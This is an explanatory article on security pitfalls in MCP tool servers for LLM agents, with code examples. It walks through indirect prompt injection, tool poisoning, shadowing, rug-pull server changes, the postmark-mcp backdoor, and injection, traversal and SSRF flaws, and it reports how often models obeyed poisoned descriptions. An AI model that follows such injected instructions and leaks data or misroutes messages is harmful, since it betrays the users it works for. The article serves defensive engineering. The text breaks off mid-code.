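# Common Developer Mistakes in Securing Tool Servers for LLM Agents, and Why They Recur Under Multi-Vector Attack

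## What a tool server does and how it can be attacked

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it cannot open a mailbox or move money. An agent is a program that gives the model a task and a set of tools, which are functions the model can request, and feeds the results back to it until the task is done. A tool server is the program that offers those functions. Beretta, Carlock and Pease, writing for the software company Elastic, point out that developers were connecting models to tools before any standard existed, through function calling and products like OpenAI's ChatGPT Plugins. However, each pairing of a model with a data source tended to need its own connector.

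Most tool servers now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. It sets a common message format so that any agent can work with any server. Its main developer kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### Host, client and server

The protocol divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the user sees, such as a coding assistant or a desktop chat program. It runs the model, keeps the conversation and asks the user for permission. The host contains one client for each server, and each client handles the messages to and from its server. A server may be a small program on the same machine or a remote service.

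Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This isolation is useful, but it applies only to the connections. The host also combines what all the clients return in the model's context, the text the model works from. Two servers that cannot exchange messages can therefore still affect each other, because the model can read text from one and then call the other.

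The isolation also means that the server receives a function name and arguments without the conversation that led to them, so it cannot directly check whether the user wanted the call.

### A careless office server

The following Python sketch shows an invented server, written carelessly on purpose. It lets an office assistant read mail and post to the company's chat system. Some chat channels allow guests from outside the company.

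```python
@tool
def read_mail(id: str):
    """Read one message, with its attachments."""
    mail = mailbox.fetch(id)
    return [mail.text] + mail.images

@tool
def send_message(channel: str, text: str):
    """Post text to a chat channel. Always post mail summaries
    to #office, unless the mail names another channel."""
    chat.post(channel, text)
    return "sent"

serve_http(host="0.0.0.0", port=8000)   # no login
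```

It works, so a developer who tested it on some mail would get tidy summaries back and could reasonably think the job was finished.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarise message 4812 for the office. The exchange follows the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) and uses JSON-RPC throughout, a plain format for calling a function in another program.

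Before anything else, the client needs to know what the server offers. It sends a `tools/list` request, and the server answers with an entry for each tool. This is the entry for the second one:

```json
{
  "name": "send_message",
  "description": "Post text to a chat channel. Always post mail summaries to #office, unless the mail names another channel.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
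      "channel": { "type": "string" },
      "text": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["channel", "text"]
  }
}
```

Tool metadata consists of the name, the description and the input schema. The schema specifies, in machine-readable form, which arguments the tool takes. Here it requires a channel and a text, and accepts any string for either.

The host now sends the user's request to the model together with the metadata of the available tools. The model reads the descriptions, picks `read_mail` and writes the argument, `"4812"`. The client wraps this in a `tools/call` request. The server fetches the mail and returns it, and the host adds the result to the model's context. Besides text, the protocol allows results to contain images, audio and links to further data.

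With the mail in its context, the model runs again and writes a second call (shortened here):

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_message",
    "arguments": {
      "channel": "#office",
      "text": "The supplier has moved the delivery to Friday."
    }
  }
}
```

The server posts the message and returns "sent", and the model tells the user that the summary has been posted. Errors return by the same route. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again, so the model also reads error text and may act on it.

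The specification recommends that hosts let the user interrupt this loop by refusing a call, and that clients show the user a call's arguments before sending them. Both are "SHOULD" rules, which an implementer may set aside for good reason, so a server's developer cannot assume that anyone has reviewed a call.

### Local and remote servers

Client and server need some channel for these messages, and the choice of channel decides who can reach the server. The protocol defines two.

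In the local transport, stdio, the client starts the server as a subprocess on the same machine. The two exchange messages, one per line, over the subprocess's standard input and output, as Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies. The server runs under the user's account and can access the user's files, but nobody can connect to it over a network.

With the remote channel, Streamable HTTP, the server runs as an independent process at a web address and accepts requests from many clients. Since the July 2026 revision, each request is self-contained and includes the protocol version and client capabilities. Earlier versions began with a handshake, and older servers still rely on one.

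The Model Context Protocol was originally meant for a single application talking to a local process over stdio, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, to which Anthropic donated the protocol. In that setting, the caller is the program that started the server. Over HTTP, the developer has to add a way to identify the caller. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, and *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) notes that the usual hosting platforms hand out public addresses without enforcing any login. If the office server is put on such a platform as it stands, anyone who finds the address can use both tools.

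A tool server can also run on the developer's own laptop but communicate over HTTP. The address `0.0.0.0` in the last line of the example makes such a server listen on every network the laptop joins. Using `127.0.0.1` instead restricts it to connections from the laptop itself, but still leaves it open to DNS rebinding. In this attack, a malicious web page changes the IP address behind its own domain name to that of the visitor's machine, and the browser then delivers the page's requests to the local server. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) therefore requires servers to check the `Origin` header, which identifies the website a browser request came from.

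### How this differs from an ordinary web API

A remote MCP server is a web API that takes requests from any program that can send them, whether or not that program is an AI assistant, and it can have any flaw that other web APIs have. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a training guide for security testers, starts from this point. If a server pastes an argument into a database query or a shell command, a hostile argument can change what the query or command does, as it could twenty years ago.

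With an ordinary API, a developer writes the calling program and decides the order of requests in advance, whereas with MCP the model works out the order from whatever is in its context. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) draws this contrast in its survey of the protocol's security. Some of the material in the model's context comes from strangers.

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in the text a model reads, so that the model follows the attacker's wishes instead of the user's. It works because the model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. The injection is indirect when the attacker hides the instructions in content the agent will fetch, such as an email or a web page. When the instructions are in tool metadata, the attack is usually called tool poisoning.

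An attacker can use indirect injection against the office server by email. The attacker first joins a chat channel that admits guests, then sends the user an email containing an instruction for the assistant to copy other recent messages to that channel. When the user asks for a summary, the model reads the email and, if it follows the instruction, calls `read_mail` several more times and then `send_message` with the attacker's channel. Every call fits the schema. The calls also come from the proper client on behalf of the proper user, so a login check would let them through. Moving the server to stdio would not help either, because the attacker never connects to it.

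Models do not always comply, and how often they do varies with the model and the attack. But the careless description makes the attack easier. It instructs the model to post summaries to #office "unless the mail names another channel", which lets whoever wrote the mail choose the destination. The attacker can cause that leak even if the model does only what the developer wrote. Padilla traces several classes of vulnerability to agents reading descriptions and retrieved content as trusted context and then writing the arguments that code will execute.

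A tool that brings in data, like `read_mail`, is a source. A tool that acts on the world by sending, writing or paying, like `send_message`, is a sink. The leak needs a source, a sink and a path between them. Here the path runs through the model's context and isn't in either function's code, so someone reviewing the functions separately could miss it.

### Flawed servers, malicious servers and the ways in

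The attacks described so far come from outside a server whose developer means well. In a malicious server, the attacker writes the descriptions, the outputs and the code. If that server runs locally, the attacker may not need to fool a model at all. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that local servers run with the same privileges as the client, so harmful code inside one can read the user's files. A well-meaning developer can repair a vulnerable server, but protection against a malicious one has to come from the host and from whoever decides to install it.

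An honest server can become malicious. Gaire and colleagues describe publishers who change a tool's definition after users have installed it, and the protocol allows a server's tool list to change over time. An honest server can also share a host with a malicious one. The office server might then receive harmful calls because the description of a stranger's weather tool contains instructions for the model to make them.

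An attacker thus has six main ways in:

- Metadata, which the server's author controls, along with anyone who can tamper with an update.
- Arguments. The model normally writes these, possibly under an attacker's influence, but a program calling the server directly can send whatever it likes.
- Tool outputs, open to anyone who can send the user a mail, edit a shared document or publish a page that a tool will fetch.
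- Images, which the same people can supply. A screenshot or scan can carry instructions that a filter for text will not catch.
- The network, for remote servers and for local ones that use HTTP.
- Other servers connected to the same host. Besides planting text in the shared context, one server can imitate another to draw its calls, and tool names need only be unique within a single server.

A multi-vector attack is one that can use several of these entry points, either chained together or as alternatives. A chain against the office server might start with an image attached to an email, rely on the rule in the description of `send_message`, and end at the unrestricted `channel` argument. The defender can stop this chain by breaking any one link. Alternatives are harder to defend against, because an attacker whose written instructions fail can try the image next, and then the open port.

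### Six developer pitfalls, and a seventh

The office server's faults are ordinary shortcuts that a busy programmer takes without thinking of them as security decisions. In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) call such a shortcut a developer pitfall, which they define as a recurring choice in implementation, configuration or interface design that makes a violation of the agent's security objectives more likely under multi-vector conditions. These objectives are chiefly confidentiality (private data stays private) and integrity (no unauthorised actions). All six of their pitfall classes, which they test with combined attacks, fit the office server example.

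| Class | The mistake | In the office server |
|---|---|---|
| P1: policy in descriptions | A tool description carries a routing or approval rule | The rule about #office and its exception |
| P2: permissive schemas | A high-risk parameter, such as a recipient or address, accepts any value | `channel` is any string |
| P3: cross-tool forwarding | Data from a source goes into a sink with no trimming and no check on the destination | Whole mails can end up in `text` |
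| P4: image-to-tool leakage | Text inside an image steers later calls, while the developer filters or logs only ordinary text | `read_mail` passes images on untouched |
| P5: missing audit logs | The server keeps no structured record of high-risk calls and their arguments | Neither tool writes a log |
| P6: unvalidated high-risk inputs | The server relies on the model to restrain itself and enforces nothing | `chat.post` runs on whatever arrives |

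P2 and P6 overlap, but they are different mistakes. The schema describes the acceptable values to the model and the client, while a check in the server's code rejects any others. A developer who writes a strict schema still has P6 if nothing on the server enforces it.

P3 and P4 concern how data moves through a running system, so Hao and Tan ask for a protocol trace, the recorded sequence of calls and results, before they report either one. They look for the other four in the server's code and interface.

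Unlike the others, P5 does not let an attacker in, but a missing log leaves the owner unable to work out afterwards what was sent and where. Developers can easily make this mistake while following the Model Context Protocol specification, which requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs, but lists the logging of tool use among its recommendations for clients.

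None of the list's six classes covers missing authentication, where a server never establishes who is calling. Hao and Tan mention misconfigured proxies and over-permissive routing among the places where mistakes arise, but their experiments ran agent and servers in a single process with no outside callers, which may explain the omission. Padilla, who tested servers on the public internet, gives authentication failures their own class. The omission matters because the other pitfalls mostly involve an attacker who has to work through the model. On the office server as written, an outsider who finds port 8000 can skip the planted email and call `read_mail` directly.

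## Writing tool descriptions and schemas, and accepting those of other servers

The function's code doesn't enforce the rule about #office in the description of `send_message`, so the rule holds only as long as the model follows it. If the model overlooks the rule, or an email leads it to send the summary elsewhere, the server still sends the message and returns "sent".

This is P1 in Hao and Tan's list. Developers understandably put rules in descriptions because models mostly follow descriptions. One added sentence changes the agent's behaviour at once, and the change will usually pass a quick test.

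An attacker can write the same kind of sentence. Suppose the host also runs a weather server, and its description includes a rule that mail summaries must also go to a channel called #archive. The model receives both rules in the same field, and nothing marks one as company policy and the other as an attack. To tell them apart, a person would have to know how the company routes its mail. If honest servers kept rules out of their descriptions, a reviewer could treat any rule as suspicious.

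The remedy is to use the description only to explain what the tool does and to enforce the rule in code. If summaries always go to #office, the developer can replace `send_message` with a `post_summary` tool that takes only the text and hard-codes the channel, so the model doesn't choose the destination.

### Free text where a list would do

Often the model does have to choose a destination, and a free-text `channel` (P2) lets it write any destination it likes. Here is the same tool with both mistakes repaired in the metadata:

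```json
{
  "name": "send_message",
  "description": "Post text to one of the company's internal chat channels.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "channel": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["#office", "#sales", "#support"]
      },
      "text": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 2000 }
    },
    "required": ["channel", "text"],
    "additionalProperties": false
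  }
}
```

The `enum` line is an allowlist, and the exception for channels named in the mail is gone. The three channels should be ones that guests cannot join, and somebody has to remove a channel from the list if that changes. The function must also enforce the list, or the server still has P6. `text` is still unrestricted, so private mail can still reach colleagues in #office who should not see it.

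Hao and Tan tested a similar repair with GPT-4.1-mini. They hid the name of an attacker's chat channel in an image attached to an email. With the careless server, the agent posted to that channel in all five runs. With the hardened server, it still read the image and posted a message every time, but never to the attacker's channel. Five runs is a small sample, and the hardened servers also had cleaner descriptions and checks in the code, so the result can't be credited to the list alone. It does show that a tool can still do its job when its destinations are restricted.

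A fixed list is impossible when the developer can't know the permitted values in advance. A sales assistant has to write to new customers, and a research assistant has to open pages nobody has listed. Several substitutes exist, and which one fits depends on the argument:

- If the recipients are many but known, the model can pass a contact's ID and the server can look up the address. An injected instruction can then pick the wrong contact but can't introduce a new one, at least while adding contacts is a separate operation with its own approval.
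- If each user has a different set of channels, the server can check the value against that user's permissions at the time of the call.
- For file paths and web addresses, the server can work out where the value really leads and compare that with a permitted folder or set of hosts. A pattern in the schema is too weak for this, because one location can have many spellings.
- For a recipient who is new to everyone, a person can approve the exact address, as the server will use it.

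Checking a value's format does little to stop an attacker from choosing the value. *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails*, by the security company Snyk, includes the full source of *postmark-mcp*, a package that let AI assistants send email through the mail service Postmark. One of its tools accepts any string as the recipient. Another requires the string to look like an email address, which catches typing errors but doesn't block an attacker's address. The code also refuses about thirty kinds of attachment and enforces a 10 MB limit, yet it will fetch those attachments from any web address the model supplies. The developer had considered what the mail service would reject but had given much less thought to who might be choosing the values.

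### Poisoned descriptions

Tool poisoning puts an attacker's instructions where P1 puts the developer's. The name comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which the security company Invariant Labs published in April 2025 with two demonstrations on Cursor, a popular coding assistant.

In one of them, the malicious tool added two numbers but also took a text argument. Its description instructed the model to fill this argument with the user's private login key and the configuration file for the user's other servers, and to chat about arithmetic in the meantime. Cursor followed these instructions. It asked the user to approve the call, but approval gave little protection because the dialog shortened the arguments and the key was not visible.

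The other demonstration used two servers, a trusted one for sending email and a malicious one that again offered addition. In the adding tool's description, the attacker claimed that all email had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. When the user asked Cursor to email a different address, it called the trusted email tool with the attacker's address as the recipient. Invariant Labs call this shadowing. The adding tool never ran, so the call log showed only the trusted tool sending email.

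Shadowing matters to honest developers because their own server carries out the attack. They can't stop a user from installing the other server or see its description, but they can restrict the arguments their own tools accept. With the repaired schema and a matching check in the function, a poisoned weather tool could at worst cause a message to go to the wrong one of three internal channels.

A client loads tool descriptions when it connects, so an attacker's text reaches the model before anyone has approved or called a tool. Trail of Bits' web guide *Model Context Protocol* calls this "line jumping". It also describes how a malicious server can hide text from people by using certain terminal control characters, which make part of a description invisible on the screen while the model still receives it.

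### How often models obey

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, August 2025) was the first large test of how often the attack works, which two demonstrations on one assistant could not establish. It used 45 real servers with 353 tools in total. For each server, language models drafted ordinary user requests and a poisoned tool for each request, and the researchers checked by hand that the server's legitimate tools could carry out the attack. The paper reports 1,348 cases, although its counts for the separate attack types add up to 1,497.

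In each test, the model received the legitimate tools and the poisoned one in its system prompt, followed by the user's harmless request. The researchers recorded the tool calls the model wrote. They counted an attack as successful only if the model used a legitimate tool to do the harm, and they excluded invalid outputs from the total.

| Attack type | What the poisoned description does | Average success |
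|---|---|---|
| Parameter tampering | States a rule that changes an argument of a legitimate call, such as an email's recipient | 46.7% |
| Hijacking, explicit trigger | Poses as a useful tool, such as a clock, and demands an unrelated action first | 36.7% |
| Hijacking, implicit trigger | Poses as a background check and demands an extra action whenever the user does something related | 26.7% |

The attack success rate averaged 36.5% across 20 model settings. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%, and Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off had the lowest, 5.1%. Parameter tampering, the most effective attack type, is the one that relies on P2, because it needs an argument that will accept the attacker's value.

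Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases. Attacks usually failed because the model ignored the poisoned text. In 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. The benchmark scores this as a failed attack because it is easy to notice, but it might still serve a real attacker's purpose.

Wang and colleagues argue that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Consistent with this, turning on Qwen3-8b's reasoning mode raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of 34.3% fits the argument less well. When the researchers put an emphatic label of importance before the malicious text, the success rate of parameter tampering against Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 47.7% to 6.4%, although such labels helped the attacker slightly across all models. All the models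 date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates don't describe current models, and the trend may have changed.

In a side experiment that bears directly on P1, the researchers took attack texts from InjecAgent, an older benchmark in which the instructions arrive in tool outputs, and pasted them into tool descriptions. Success against Qwen3-8b fell to 0.1% or less. Their explanation is that a bare command in a description gives the model no occasion to act on it, while an effective one has a condition, an action and a plausible reason. The office server's rule to use #office when posting a mail summary has both a condition and an action. Developers who put policy in descriptions are therefore using a form that also works for attackers.

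Hao and Tan found a lower success rate for tool poisoning, 22.6% of 860 runs on four OpenAI models. GPT-4o-mini, which both studies tested, had a rate of 61.8% in MCPTox and 25.0% in theirs. Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring, because MCPTox judged the call the model wrote, whereas Hao and Tan required a recorded chain from the poisoned text to an actual leak or unauthorised action. The attacks and tools also differed. A developer can conclude that the attack often works on models of that generation, but can't use either percentage to predict the rate on another system.

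### Servers that change after approval

Reading a server's descriptions before installing it protects the user only until the server changes. Invariant Labs calls it a rug pull when a server alters its descriptions after the client has approved them. Willison (2025) relayed an early warning from Elena Cross that a tool could look safe on day one and be rerouting API keys by day seven.

Postmark-mcp, the first malicious MCP server reported in use, turned malicious about two days after its release, through a change to its code. According to Snyk, its first version appeared on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, on 15 September 2025. Version 1.0.16 followed on 17 September, as The Hacker News (2025) reported, and added one line to a function that sends email. The line put the developer's address in the blind-copy field. Users' mail still arrived and the tool still reported success,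 so neither the user nor the model could tell that a copy had gone elsewhere. In the source that Snyk printed, only one of the two sending functions contains the line, so mail built from templates was not copied.

Snyk's dates leave very little time for the package to have earned trust before the backdoor appeared. Koi, the security company that found the backdoor, nevertheless describes a betrayal of long-standing trust after 15 good versions, and Postmark, which had nothing to do with the package, also says that the impostor "built trust over 15 versions". Koi's estimate of the damage is shaky too. Koi starts from 1,500 downloads a week, guesses that a fifth were in active use, and arrives at 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. The Hacker News gives 1,643 downloads for the package's whole life, so the weekly figure covers more or less the only week the package was available. The theft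 was real, but nobody has published a count of the victims.

The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but copies that people had already installed kept running.

A more recent campaign, reported in *Deadbugz* (Fogel, August 2026), did use descriptions. Its server, productivity-suite, offers to format and summarise text. After a client's third tool call, the server starts returning different metadata, which contains instructions for the agent to look for login keys and cloud credentials and not to mention doing so. Someone used one GitHub account to open 23 pull requests within 74 minutes, proposing to add the server or a related script to other people's projects. None had been merged when Fogel checked, and the report documents no victims.

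Because of the delay, a tester who connects, lists the tools and tries one or two sees only harmless text. But the hostile text was in the server's public source code from the beginning, where anyone who read the code could have found it.

### Pinning and re-approval

The usual defence is pinning, in which the client stores a copy or fingerprint of the metadata the user approved and compares it with what the server sends later. Invariant Labs proposed this in April 2025, and Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) describes a working version, mcp-context-protector, which sits between the host and a server.

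When the user first adds a server, the program blocks everything, so the model sees none of the server's text. The user then reviews the server's general instructions and its tool and parameter descriptions, in which the program replaces control characters that can hide text on a terminal with visible characters. Once the user approves, the program saves the configuration and lets the tools through.

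If a tool's description or parameters later change, or a new tool appears, the program withholds that tool until the user approves it. If the general instructions change, it blocks the whole server. With productivity-suite, the program would withhold the altered tool descriptions after the third call, even though the user had approved the server in good faith. Fogel likewise advises clients to store fingerprints at approval and to ask for approval again when a definition changes.

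Pinning has several gaps:

- It compares metadata, so it misses a change of behaviour behind the same description. The new line in postmark-mcp altered no tool's name, description or schema. Fixing the package version as well, which Invariant Labs also recommend, would have protected someone who had installed version 1.0.15, but not someone who arrived two days later. With a remote server, the user has no package to fix.
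- If the first description was already poisoned and the user approved it, pinning preserves the poison.
- People get tired of approving. Trail of Bits concede this, and suggest that organisations whose servers change often should have security engineers do the reviews centrally.
- Like the servers themselves, the program can't see the conversation, so it can't tell whether a call matches what the user asked for.

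The server's developer can make review easier by writing short descriptions that state only what each tool does. Such a description will rarely need to change, and a reviewer can approve it in seconds. Routing rules in a description have to change whenever the company reorganises its channels, and each change would look to the client like a possible rug pull. A schema that lists a different set of channels every week causes the same problem, which is a reason to keep a frequently changing allowlist on the server and out of the metadata.

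The proposed Extended Tool Definition Interface would have publishers sign their tool definitions. A signature would show that a definition came from its publisher unaltered, but it would not help if the publisher were the attacker. Signing would also make server authors and host makers manage cryptographic keys, which the protocol does not currently require.

### Can a warning do the work of a check?

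The advice so far has been to keep descriptions plain, and most already are. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, July 2026) examines the metadata of 1,856 tools from 100 servers on GitHub. About 65% of the tool descriptions state only the basic function, in about fifteen tokens on average. Another 28% add working constraints, such as the required input format. Only 7.00% of tool descriptions and 1.83% of parameter descriptions contain any security guidance.

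Shi and colleagues see a missed opportunity in these figures, but the figures don't measure how many servers are unsafe. A tool with a one-line description may have thorough checks in its code, and the classification covers wording, so it can't show how many tools restrict a recipient or path to permitted values. The sample also over-represents popular projects and leaves out servers that generate their tool definitions at runtime.

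Their remedy, SpellSmith, adds security text to tool descriptions and leaves the server's code unchanged. It targets taint-style vulnerabilities, in which untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation, such as a shell command, unchecked. SpellSmith first tries to infer from a tool's metadata which capability is dangerous, which arguments an attacker might control and which kinds of flaw could follow. It then rewrites the description to list those risks and the requests the model should reject. Finally, before a call runs, a reflection step prompts the model to reconsider the user's intent, the tool and the arguments, and to refuse or revise the call if something looks wrong.

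By contrast, Hao and Tan harden their servers by removing policy from the descriptions and putting checks in the code. SpellSmith's instructions about what to reject look very much like the approval directives in Hao and Tan's definition of P1.

SpellSmith does extremely well on its own test. Shi and colleagues wrote 792 malicious prompts based on real vulnerabilities and tried them on GPT-4o. The table gives the trial-level success rate, the share of all attempts that worked.

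| Text in the tool description | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Original description | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning about taint-style flaws | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning about the flaw SpellSmith identified | 6.69% | 0.04% |

In the third row, a deliberately incorrect warning achieved about 94% of the reduction that the correct warning did, and more than a true but general warning did. GPT-4o therefore can't have been relying mainly on accurate information about the flaw. More likely, the mention of a specific danger made it look again at the requests, which were suspicious enough that a second look worked. The reflection column supports this explanation. With the original description and no warning, asking the model to think again cut attack success to 2.19%, well below the rate with the correct warning alone.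 GPT-4o could recognise most of these attacks, but it went ahead with more than half of them when it wasn't prompted to check.

Once reflection is in place, the accuracy of the warning makes little practical difference. Shi and colleagues also count the cases in which at least one attempt succeeded, which were four out of 792 (0.51%) with the wrong warning and one out of 792 (0.13%) with the right one.

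The warnings may instead have made GPT-4o refuse more requests of every kind. Every prompt in the test was malicious, so a model that rejected all requests would have scored a perfect 0%. A false warning that can stop an attack can presumably stop a legitimate call too, but the experiment included no legitimate calls, so the warnings' effect on ordinary use remains unknown.

The test also assumes a trustworthy server and an attack that comes through the user's prompt, so it provides little evidence about poisoned descriptions. SpellSmith and tool poisoning both work because tool descriptions influence what models do. Another server on the same host could supply a description stating that the security review had already taken place, and the model would have to choose which description to follow.

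The results are still encouraging for someone who has to use a server but can't change its code. Shi and colleagues have this situation in mind, and they note that code fixes take effort and sometimes fail. A host could add a reflection step to every sensitive call without waiting for any server's developer, and on this evidence it should do that before rewriting descriptions.

A developer who controls the server has no such excuse. The warning changes how often the model writes a dangerous call, but the function still runs any call it receives. An outsider who reaches an open port bypasses the model, so the warning has no effect. Even with the correct warning, 6.69% of attempts through the model succeeded. These came from only 9.09% of the cases, so successful attacks seem to cluster, and an attacker who finds a prompt that works has a good chance of being able to use it again. In the office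 server, a warning about outside channels might make leaks rarer, but three lines in `send_message` that reject any channel not on the list would stop every post to the attacker's channel, whatever the model had read.

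## Checking arguments before the server acts on them

Those three lines belong in the function because it is the last code to run before the server sends the message. Without them the server has P6, because it acts on the model's arguments without checking that they are sensible.

Web developers know that a form field may contain anything, but they can easily trust a tool's arguments because these come from the company's own assistant, are neatly formatted, and nearly always look reasonable during testing. But the model may copy a phrase from an attacker's email into an argument. If the function then passes that argument to a shell, file system, database or network client without checking it, the attacker can influence that operation. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes servers that insert model-written parameters directly into database queries or pass them to functions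 that execute code.

The input schema offers limited protection, because a value of the right type can still be harmful. For example, lanhu-mcp, a server that manages project messages, has a tool that takes a web address as a string and extracts a project number from it. The developer expected the project number to be digits, but the code never checks this before putting the value into a file path. In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) used this flaw to read files outside the intended folder with an argument that fitted the schema.

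Some servers don't even enforce the required format. Of the 414 live servers that Padilla audited, 83 accepted arguments that violated the schema or messages that violated the protocol.

### Command injection

Many tools wrap a program that already exists, such as Git or npm. The quick way to run one is to write the command line as text and give it to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Snyk's *Building Secure MCP Servers* illustrates this with a tool that looks up JavaScript packages. In Python it would look like this:

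```python
# Careless: a shell interprets the whole string
subprocess.run(f"npm view {package}", shell=True)

# Safe: no shell, and only plain package names
if not re.fullmatch(r"[a-z0-9][a-z0-9._-]*", package):
    raise ValueError("not a package name")
subprocess.run(["npm", "view", package])
```

A semicolon separates commands in a shell. If a server inserts a package name into a shell command, and the name contains a semicolon followed by more text, the shell runs that text as a second command. Starting npm directly and passing the name as a single argument prevents this, because no shell interprets the semicolon.

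Putting quotation marks around a value doesn't make it safe to insert into a command. The developer of context-sync, a server with a Git tool, put a file path inside double quotes, but a path that contains a double quote closes them early. In bytebot, a computer-use agent with about 11,000 stars on GitHub, a file-writing tool inserts the path into commands that run with administrator rights. Sun and colleagues used one crafted path to take full control of the container in which bytebot runs.

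The pattern check in the safe version is still needed after the shell is removed, because most command-line programs treat an argument that starts with a dash as an option. Until version 2025.12.17, Anthropic's mcp-server-git passed arguments from its `git_diff` and `git_checkout` tools to Git unchecked. He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, describe how an attacker could pass `--output`, which makes Git write its result to a file. Their main lesson, to avoid the shell, is good advice but would not have been enough here, since Git itself interprets the option.

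A reviewer can search for the calls that start a shell (`shell=True` in Python, `exec` and `execSync` in Node.js) and check whether any part of the command comes from an argument. For the remaining calls, the reviewer needs to check whether an argument can begin with a dash.

### Path traversal

A tool that reads files from one folder usually joins the folder's path to a name the model supplies. In a path, `..` means the parent folder, so a name with enough `..` segments can reach the rest of the disk, which on a developer's laptop includes login keys and cloud credentials.

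```python
BASE = Path("/srv/docs").resolve()

# Careless
return (BASE / name).read_text()

# Safe
path = (BASE / name).resolve()      # the real location
if not path.is_relative_to(BASE):
    raise ValueError("outside the documents folder")
return path.read_text()
```

Plenty of servers have a check that nearly works:

- The check compares paths as plain text. `/srv/docs-private` begins with `/srv/docs`, so a simple prefix test lets it through. Snyk's recommended code avoids this by adding a separator before it compares.
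- The check ignores symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. Snyk's code has this gap. It uses Node's `path.resolve`, which tidies the text of a path without looking at the disk, so a link inside the folder can still lead out of it. Node's `fs.realpath` follows links, as does `resolve` in the Python above.
- The check fails and the work goes on. The documentation server of Mastra, an AI framework, detected the traversal, logged it and reported that it had found nothing. It then passed the same path to a second function that suggests nearby folders, and so leaked the names of folders elsewhere on the disk.
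- The check misses an argument. A user can restrict mcp-server-git to one repository, but before the December 2025 release the server did not properly compare the `repo_path` argument with that restriction.

A reviewer of such code can follow the variable from the check to the line that opens the file. The code should open the path it checked, and if the check fails, it should do nothing except report the error.

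### SQL injection

The old form of this mistake builds a database query by pasting a value into it. The remedy is just as old:

```python
# Careless: the name becomes part of the query's text
db.execute(f"SELECT email FROM customers WHERE name = '{name}'")

# Safe: the query is fixed and the name travels separately
db.execute("SELECT email FROM customers WHERE name = %s", (name,))
```

Placeholders like `%s` work only for values, so a developer who needs a variable table or database name has to take it from an allowlist. The MCP server for Apache Doris, an analytics database, didn't do this. Akamai, a cloud and security company, found the flaw in a review of about 300 official MCP servers, which it presented in 2026. The server had a security manager that verified each user's login token, assigned a clearance level and validated queries. But the function that ran queries also took a database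 name, `db_name`, and put it unchecked at the front of the query. The validator examined only the first part of the query, so an attacker could add their own statements. Apache patched the server in December 2025.

Placeholders don't help when the argument is itself a query, as it is in many database tools. Developers often want such a tool to be read-only, so they check that the query begins with SELECT. StarTree did this in its server for Apache Pinot, another analytics database. The server also listened on every network and required no login, so anyone who could reach it could read any table. This flaw received the highest possible severity score, 10.0. Akamai also warns of a full takeover of the database, though the queries it describes only read data. StarTree has since added an optional login, but the weak check is still in the code.

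Snyk explains why checking a query's first word fails. In PostgreSQL, a SELECT can call built-in functions that disconnect other users or tie up the server. Some database servers will also run a second statement after a semicolon, which can delete a table. The database company Xata ran queries inside a read-only transaction, but a query could begin with the command that ends the transaction.

A better approach is to enforce the limits in the database. The server logs in with an account that can only read a few named tables, and it sends queries in a mode that allows one statement at a time. If the questions are predictable, the developer can write the queries in advance and let the model choose one and fill in the values. Snyk recommends all of this, but the line in its recipe that revokes the new account's right to use built-in functions has no effect, because PostgreSQL grants that right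 to every account through a group called PUBLIC. Snyk's suggested list of forbidden words is also a weak defence, because whoever writes it has to think of every dangerous function.

A reviewer should look for queries built by joining strings and for any check of a query's first word, then find out what the server's database account is allowed to do.

The third project in Akamai's review, Alibaba's server for its RDS database service, let anyone search descriptions of the database's tables without logging in. This is more a failure to identify the caller than to check an argument, and Alibaba declined to fix it. Akamai calls the three projects representative samples of a broader problem but gives no results for the rest of the roughly 300 servers, so the review doesn't establish a failure rate of 1%. The three cases do show that backing from an established project doesn't guarantee that a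 server checks its arguments.

### Server-side request forgery, and a patch that failed

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), the attacker makes the server fetch an address that the attacker can't reach. The harmful argument is an ordinary, well-formed web address. A server inside a company network can open internal administration pages. A server on a rented cloud machine can often get the machine's credentials from the metadata endpoint, a special local address. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists both targets.

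Markdownify is a server that converts web pages and documents into Markdown. Shi and colleagues show that its `webpage-to-markdown` tool checked only that a URL was present before fetching it. If an attacker got the model to request an internal page, the tool would return the page's content to the agent's context. Raul Onitza-Klugman of Snyk reported the flaw, which received the identifier CVE-2025-5276 in May 2025.

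The developer then added two checks, shown here in simplified form:

```js
const target = new URL(args.url);
if (!["http:", "https:"].includes(target.protocol))
  throw new Error("Only http: and https: are allowed");
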